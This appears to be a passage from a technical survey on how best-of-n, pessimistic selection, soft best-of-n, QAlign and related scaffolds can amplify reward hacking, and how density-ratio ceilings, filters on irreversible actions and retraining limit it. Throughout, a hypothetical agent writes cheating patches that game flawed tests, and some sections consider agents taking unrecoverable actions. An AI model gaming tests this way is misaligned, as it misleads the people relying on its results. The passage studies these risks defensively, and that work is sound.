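If the scaffold selects only once, among n finished runs, the density ratio is at most n, but improving the score takes more computing time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this in a simplified model where the steps are independent and a run's score is the average of its steps' scores. In this model, nearly all long runs get close to the same score, so the number of runs needed for a given improvement grows exponentially with their length unless the scaffold selects at each step.

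Suppose each step is good half the time, and the developer wants three-quarters of the steps to be good. Choosing the better of two candidates at each step is enough, whatever the length of the run. Choosing among finished runs requires many more candidates, because only about 1 in 48 runs of 20 steps is that good, and only about 1 in 3.5 million runs of 100 steps.

In this example, selecting finished runs doesn't keep the agent closer to the base policy than stepwise selection does at the same quality. For 100 steps, the KL divergence is about 13 nats with stepwise selection and at most 14 with the best of 3.5 million runs. Selecting finished runs acts as a limit because moving further from the base policy takes so many more runs, with each doubling adding at most about 0.7 nats. The paper acknowledges that real steps depend on one another, so the exact figures won't carry over to agents.

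Selecting among n written plans has the same limit and costs much less computing, but plans are harder to check.

The limit also has to apply to each task separately. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) describes a scaffold that divides a fixed number of samples among several prompts. It draws a few responses to each prompt, estimates how much further sampling would raise each prompt's best score, and gives the remaining samples to the prompts that would benefit most. On a standard set of chat prompts, this consistently beat an equal division and remained competitive with equal divisions that used 20% more samples.

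A scaffold that divides a fixed number of samples among tasks can exceed the average per-task limit on one of them. If it has 1,000 samples for ten tasks and uses 50 to explore each one, it could give the remaining 500 to a single task. That task would receive 550 samples, even though the average is 100.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, set out to protect true quality, and their rule also limits distance from the base policy. They begin with coverage, a measure of how well the base policy π covers the outputs of a better target policy π*:

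$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

C is the target's average density ratio. If the target returns only honest repairs to the booking bug, in their usual proportions, C is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A target concentrated on very rare outputs has a much larger C.

Coverage limits how large the verifier's average error can be. Let ε² be the average squared difference between the proxy score and true quality on the base policy's outputs. For any policy with coverage C, the average size of the error is at most √(Cε²). If ε is 0.01, the average error is at most 0.01 for the base policy, but it could reach 0.1 for a policy with C = 100. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every selection method falls short of the target by at least a quarter of √(Cε²).

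Best-of-N can do worse than that even with the best N. Its worst-case shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3) instead of ε, so with ε = 0.001 it is roughly 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. A larger N makes both good responses and badly overrated ones more likely to appear, as in Sriraman and Block's analysis.

#### Separating the number of samples from the strength of selection

The pessimistic rule uses a separate setting, β, for the strength of selection. It aims to return each response y with probability

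$$p(y) = \pi(y)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where r̂ is the proxy score and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's density ratio therefore rises in a straight line with its score above the cut-off.

```
draw N responses and use their scores to estimate the cut-off
draw up to N fresh responses, one at a time:
    accept each with a probability proportional to its score above the cut-off
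    return the first one accepted
if none is accepted, return one more ordinary draw
```

If scores range from 0 to R, the density ratio under the exact rule is at most 1 + R/β, no matter how many samples the scaffold draws. Drawing more samples only makes the procedure approximate that rule more closely.

Suppose the flawed booking tests give a cheating patch a score of 1, an honest repair 0.9 and any other patch 0. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.58, and the pessimistic rule returns a cheating patch about 4% of the time and an honest repair 96% of the time. Best-of-100 returns a cheating patch 63% of the time. But with β = 0.001, the pessimistic rule always returns a cheating patch. In theory, the best β is about ε/√C, but a developer may not know ε or C.

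The guarantee also applies only to averages. In this theory, true quality cannot fall below zero, so a patch that deletes the customer database counts as no worse than one that does nothing. The ceiling on the density ratio gives more protection against rare disasters than the theorem about quality does.

#### Tests on small models

Huang and colleagues compared pessimistic selection with best-of-8,192 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the smallest of four reward models lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary sampling. Pessimistic selection with the same reward model raised accuracy by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N was slightly more accurate than pessimistic selection.

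Pessimistic selection had a higher average than best-of-N in 8 of the 12 comparisons for Phi-3-Mini, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimistic selection, because the results use the best β but a fixed N of 8,192. A developer who could tune N might see little difference. Huang and colleagues suspect that there is little room for improvement when answers are simply right or wrong, because their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case.

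#### Penalizing or excluding unusual outputs

Other methods are designed to identify responses the verifier is likely to misjudge. Yu et al., in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of atypical responses but keep the best-of-n rule, so the density ratio is still at most n. They train an error model on typical responses and use its prediction error on a new response to decide how much to deduct. They report that this substantially reduces reward hacking, but their proof covers only a simplified linear setting.

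*Best-of-Majority* (2025) removes answers that are rare among the samples before it compares scores. In the booking example, if the scaffold required an answer to appear at least five times in 100 samples, the 1% cheat would qualify only about 0.3% of the time. This protects against rare behaviour better than any ceiling on ratios, but it works only when a program can recognise two outputs as the same answer. If honest patches are worded in many different ways, they could all be removed, leaving a cheat that is always worded the same way.

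### Sampling by reward instead of taking the maximum

Soft best-of-n, one of the variants that HedgeTune can tune, returns response i of n with a probability proportional to e^(r_i/τ), where r_i is its score. The temperature τ controls how strongly the scaffold prefers high scores. At a very high temperature the choice is random, and as τ approaches zero it becomes ordinary best-of-n. With many samples, the result approaches a fixed distribution:

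$$p(y) \propto \pi(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\tau}$$

This distribution has the highest average proxy score of any with the same KL divergence from the base policy. In the booking example with τ = 0.1, sampling from it returns a cheat about 8% of the time.

The density ratio is at most n or e^(R/τ), whichever is smaller. For scores from 0 to 1 and τ = 0.1, e^(R/τ) is about 22,000, while the pessimistic rule's ceiling with β = 0.1 is 11. The two settings aren't directly comparable, but the difference in how they scale is important, because halving β roughly doubles the pessimistic ceiling, whereas halving τ squares e^(R/τ). Huang and colleagues make a similar point about computing time, noting that sampling exactly from this distribution can require an exponential number of draws.

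For scores from 0 to 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of the target from the actual output is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)$$

With τ = 0.5, 100 samples reduce this bound to 0.014 nats, but with τ = 0.1, reaching the same bound takes about 400,000 samples. The paper's only numerical example has three possible outputs, so it gives little evidence of how much true quality the method would preserve in practice.

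#### QAlign

A scaffold can aim for the same distribution by revising one response many times. QAlign, from *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025), is one such method.

As in Karan and Du's power sampling, the model repeatedly rewrites everything after a random point, and the scaffold accepts or rejects each rewrite at random. The odds of acceptance here favour higher scores, whereas power sampling favours likelier text. The scaffold then chooses a final answer from the responses collected.

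If the score changes by Δ, the probability of accepting the rewrite is

$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{\Delta/\tau}\,\frac{\text{old length}}{\text{new length}}\right\}$$

The method needs only the ability to continue a text, so it also works with models whose probabilities are private.

According to Faria and Smith, more revisions bring QAlign closer to a fixed target distribution. Under strong assumptions, best-of-n resembles the same kind of distribution, but with a temperature that falls as n grows. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a temperature of about 0.42 for 100 samples and 0.27 for 10,000.

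With 1,024 samples, QAlign averaged 67.1% and best-of-n averaged 53.5% across five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Both methods used a general-purpose reward model and an open model with 8 billion weights. A single response averaged about 43%, judging by the reported improvement, so even best-of-1,024 was better than no selection.

Voting accounts for about two-thirds of QAlign's lead over best-of-n. QAlign's last step returns the most common answer among its samples for questions with a definite answer, and the response most similar to the others for open-ended questions. The same kind of vote over ordinary samples, with no reward model, scored 62.3%, about two-thirds of the way from best-of-n's score to QAlign's.

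Voting also removes the guarantee that the final answer stays within the ceiling of e^(R/τ). If the most common answer has a 40% share of the target distribution, a vote over many samples almost always returns it, which makes its probability about 2.5 times what it is in the target. This helps with rare behaviour, since a cheat with an 8% share would almost never win.

An agent could use the same method on a whole run if the scaffold can restore the environment to the chosen point. The agent still carries out the actions in each rewrite that is rejected, so 1,000 revisions create about as many opportunities for accidents as a large tree search.

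### Adapting to the scores

A fixed selection rule may be too cautious for one prompt and too bold for another. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose between pessimistic selection and soft best-of-n according to how the highest scores are distributed. They recommend caution when many responses score close to the maximum, which they call a heavy tail, because a bold rule then gains little and risks selecting responses that the verifier overrates. They recommend a bolder rule when high scores are very rare, because a cautious one may never return a high-scoring response.

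The procedure estimates the heaviness of the tail, κ, from the top √N scores. It converts this to a number α between 1 and 2, and gives each response a weight of

$$w = \left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\frac{\hat r}{\tau}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \kappa_0}$$

where κ₀ is a typical value of κ, such as the median over many prompts. The scaffold then picks a response at random according to these weights. As α approaches 1, this becomes soft best-of-n.

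The ceiling on the density ratio depends strongly on α. For scores from 0 to 1 and τ = 0.1, it is 11 when α = 2, 36 when α = 1.5, and about 22,000 as α approaches 1, although the ratio can never exceed the number of samples. The scaffold therefore raises the density ratio most on prompts where high scores are rare. These may be hard problems with a rare excellent answer, or problems where only cheating scores well, and the distribution of scores alone isn't enough to tell which.

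Hsu and colleagues tested up to 1,024 samples from small models on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and chat prompts. As the number of samples grew, the true quality of responses selected by best-of-n and soft best-of-n eventually fell, while pessimistic selection stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached higher true quality than pessimistic selection and did not decline later.

Part of that advantage may depend on how they wrote the pessimistic rule. Their formula has no cut-off, so even at its strongest setting it selects responses in proportion to their scores, whereas Huang and colleagues' version can exclude low-scoring responses completely. If the experiments used the formula without the cut-off, their results understate what pessimistic selection can do.

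The method is also hard to apply to agents. Hsu and colleagues warn that the tail estimate is noisy below 50 samples, and an agent that makes five attempts would estimate the tail from two scores.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Unlike the limits above on how a scaffold chooses, a bar on irreversible actions restricts what the agent can do while it searches. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives emails, financial trades and medication as examples of actions that a search can't backtrack from.

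According to *POLAR* (2026), an action in classical planning is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would take too many resources to be practical.

*WebOperator* (2025) identifies destructive actions on websites with simple rules, an approach that Koh and colleagues suggested. Scrolling and buttons with labels such as "back" or "search" are safe. Requests that only retrieve data are usually safe, but those that submit, change or delete data probably aren't. *WebOperator* doesn't ban destructive actions outright, but after the agent takes one, the scaffold discards the earlier states and starts a new search from the current one. This prevents the search from backtracking to a state that no longer exists, but it doesn't prevent the damage caused by the action.

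*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by how far someone could recover from them, and asks for approval before calls in the three least recoverable classes. Its classifier relies on the developer's claim that backups and recovery commands exist. Even when they do, recovery may be incomplete, since people may remember a public message after the agent deletes it.

Other systems let the agent act and then repair the result. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these compensating actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS records its actions so that a separate agent can undo them.

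A filter can reduce accidents on discarded branches. In the earlier example of 20 branches that might email real customers, a filter that blocks 95% of these emails would cut the share of searches with an accident from 18% to about 1%.

This calculation assumes that the search doesn't favour the emails that the filter misses. If emailing customers raises the proxy score, the scaffold will tend to keep the branches where an email got through. A stricter filter would miss fewer emails, but it would also block harmless actions and require approval more often.

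Filtering out irreversible actions does little to keep the remaining behaviour close to the base policy. Removing actions that the agent would have taken 20% of the time makes each remaining action 1.25 times as likely, and the search can then select among them as strongly as before. A cheating patch in an isolated copy of the code is reversible, so the filter would let it through. Some tasks require an irreversible action, such as sending an email that the user asked for. The scaffold can draft the email during the search and ask the user before sending it.

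The table compares the limits for scores from 0 to 1.

| Limit | Largest density ratio | What it mainly protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance of 100 for the whole run | 100 | Closeness to the base policy | Weak selection at each step |
| One choice among n finished runs or plans | n | Closeness to the base policy | n complete runs, or a verifier that can judge plans |
| Pessimistic selection | 1 + 1/β | Average true quality, and closeness to the base policy | Many samples, and a setting that depends on unknown errors |
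| Soft best-of-n | n or e^(1/τ), whichever is smaller | Average proxy score for a given KL divergence | Many samples at low temperatures |
| QAlign | e^(1/τ) before the final vote | Average true quality, in tests | Many revisions, one after another |
| Best-of-Tails | Between 1 + 1/τ and e^(1/τ), and at most the number of samples | Average true quality, in tests | At least 50 samples, and extra settings |
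| Barring irreversible actions | No useful limit | People and systems affected by the search | Approval requests, and tasks the agent can't finish alone |

### When the base policy is already unsafe

A ceiling on the density ratio protects people only if the harm is already rare. If an agent cheats in 40% of ordinary runs, a ceiling of 2.5 still allows selection to make it cheat every time. A ceiling of 100 does not limit any behaviour that occurs in more than 1% of ordinary runs. Pessimistic selection has the same weakness, because it treats the verifier as most reliable on the base policy's usual outputs.

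This is a serious objection for current agents, since reward training may already have made some exploits common. But developers can measure common behaviour with a few hundred ordinary runs, which will reveal a habit that appears in 5% of them. They can then retrain the model or fix the tests before adding any search. The limit then deals with behaviour too rare to find in those runs. This combination works reasonably well, except for harms that are moderately rare and hard to recognise.

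### Selecting again outside the limit

A scaffold can control its own selection but not what the user does with the results. If a scaffold follows an allowance of 100, and a user runs it 50 times and keeps the best result, the density ratio can reach 5,000. In the booking example, a 0.1-quantilizer returns a cheat 10% of the time with the flawed tests. A user who runs it 20 times and keeps the patch with the highest test score will get a cheat about 88% of the time.

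A user can run a search without intending anything bad. Someone who keeps pressing a "try again" button until the tests pass is running a retry loop, and a company that buys patches from several agents and merges the best one is reranking them.

A provider could include reruns in the allowance. If it permits up to 20 runs on the same task and wants a total ratio of 100, each run can have a ratio of 5. It could also save the first result and return it whenever the user repeats the request, so the user has nothing new to select from. Both measures fail if the user rewords the request or opens another account, and neither applies to a model that the user runs privately. They would therefore prevent accidental selection much better than deliberate selection.

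### The pressure to search more

Developers also have a reason to avoid strict limits, because search improves results. In Koh and colleagues' web tests, using only reranking, which has a lower ceiling, would have lowered the success rate by seven points. Raman and colleagues, citing Gao and colleagues, note that best-of-N may need as many as 10,000 samples to compete with training. A developer who stops at 100 samples may therefore lose customers to one who uses more.

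The pressure is weaker where extra selection lowers true quality, since a developer who can measure the decline has a selfish reason to stop. But that reason applies only beyond the peak in quality, and the density ratio at the peak may already be too high for safety. And if customers compare agents by benchmark scores rather than true quality, an agent that exploits the tests will look better as its search gets stronger.

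An agent with a better verifier can achieve more under the same limit on the ratio. With sound booking tests, a ratio of about 3.3 is enough to return an honest repair every time. But on tasks where almost every ordinary attempt fails, success requires a high ratio however good the verifier is, so a strict limit would noticeably reduce the agent's success rate.

### Training the model to imitate the search

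A developer could avoid repeated search by training the model to imitate what the search returns. Hsu and colleagues suggest this for their adaptive rule, since a trained model would need only one sample.

Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, show that if the reward is accurate, soft best-of-n with unlimited samples has the same output distribution as ideal reward training with a KL penalty. They also propose reaching that distribution without reinforcement learning, by drawing ordinary responses, weighting each by e^(r/τ), and training the model to predict the heavily weighted ones. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also treats best-of-n and reward training as two ways of reweighting the same original model.

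Training therefore builds the limit into the weights. A density ratio measured relative to the new model understates the total change, as in the earlier example of repeated training on best-of-10 outputs. Further selection also takes less compute, because every sample from the new model already includes the effect of the earlier search.

Training a model on the selected outputs also makes the ceiling less certain. A scaffold that returns one of 100 samples can make an output at most 100 times as likely as it was under the original model, but a trained model only approximates the outputs it learned from. If a few of those outputs exploited faulty tests, the model might use the same trick on tasks where the original model never would have.

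A developer who keeps the original model can cap the density ratio after training. For each output y, the scaffold computes its probability P(y) under the original model and Q(y) under the trained one, and accepts it with probability min{1, cP(y)/Q(y)}. If the scaffold accepts a fraction A of all outputs, each output is at most c/A times as likely among the accepted outputs as under the original model. This could work for short answers. In a long agent run, small differences at each token multiply into such a large Q(y)/P(y) that the scaffold might reject almost everything.

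Training can also make later search safer if the training data filter is better than the scaffold's verifier. Suppose reviewers remove most of the cheating patches from the training data, and the share of cheats in ordinary runs falls from 1% to 0.1%. Best-of-100 with the flawed test would then return a cheat at most 10% of the time, compared with 63% before. This depends on what the reviewers can recognise, because any exploit they miss becomes part of the new base policy.
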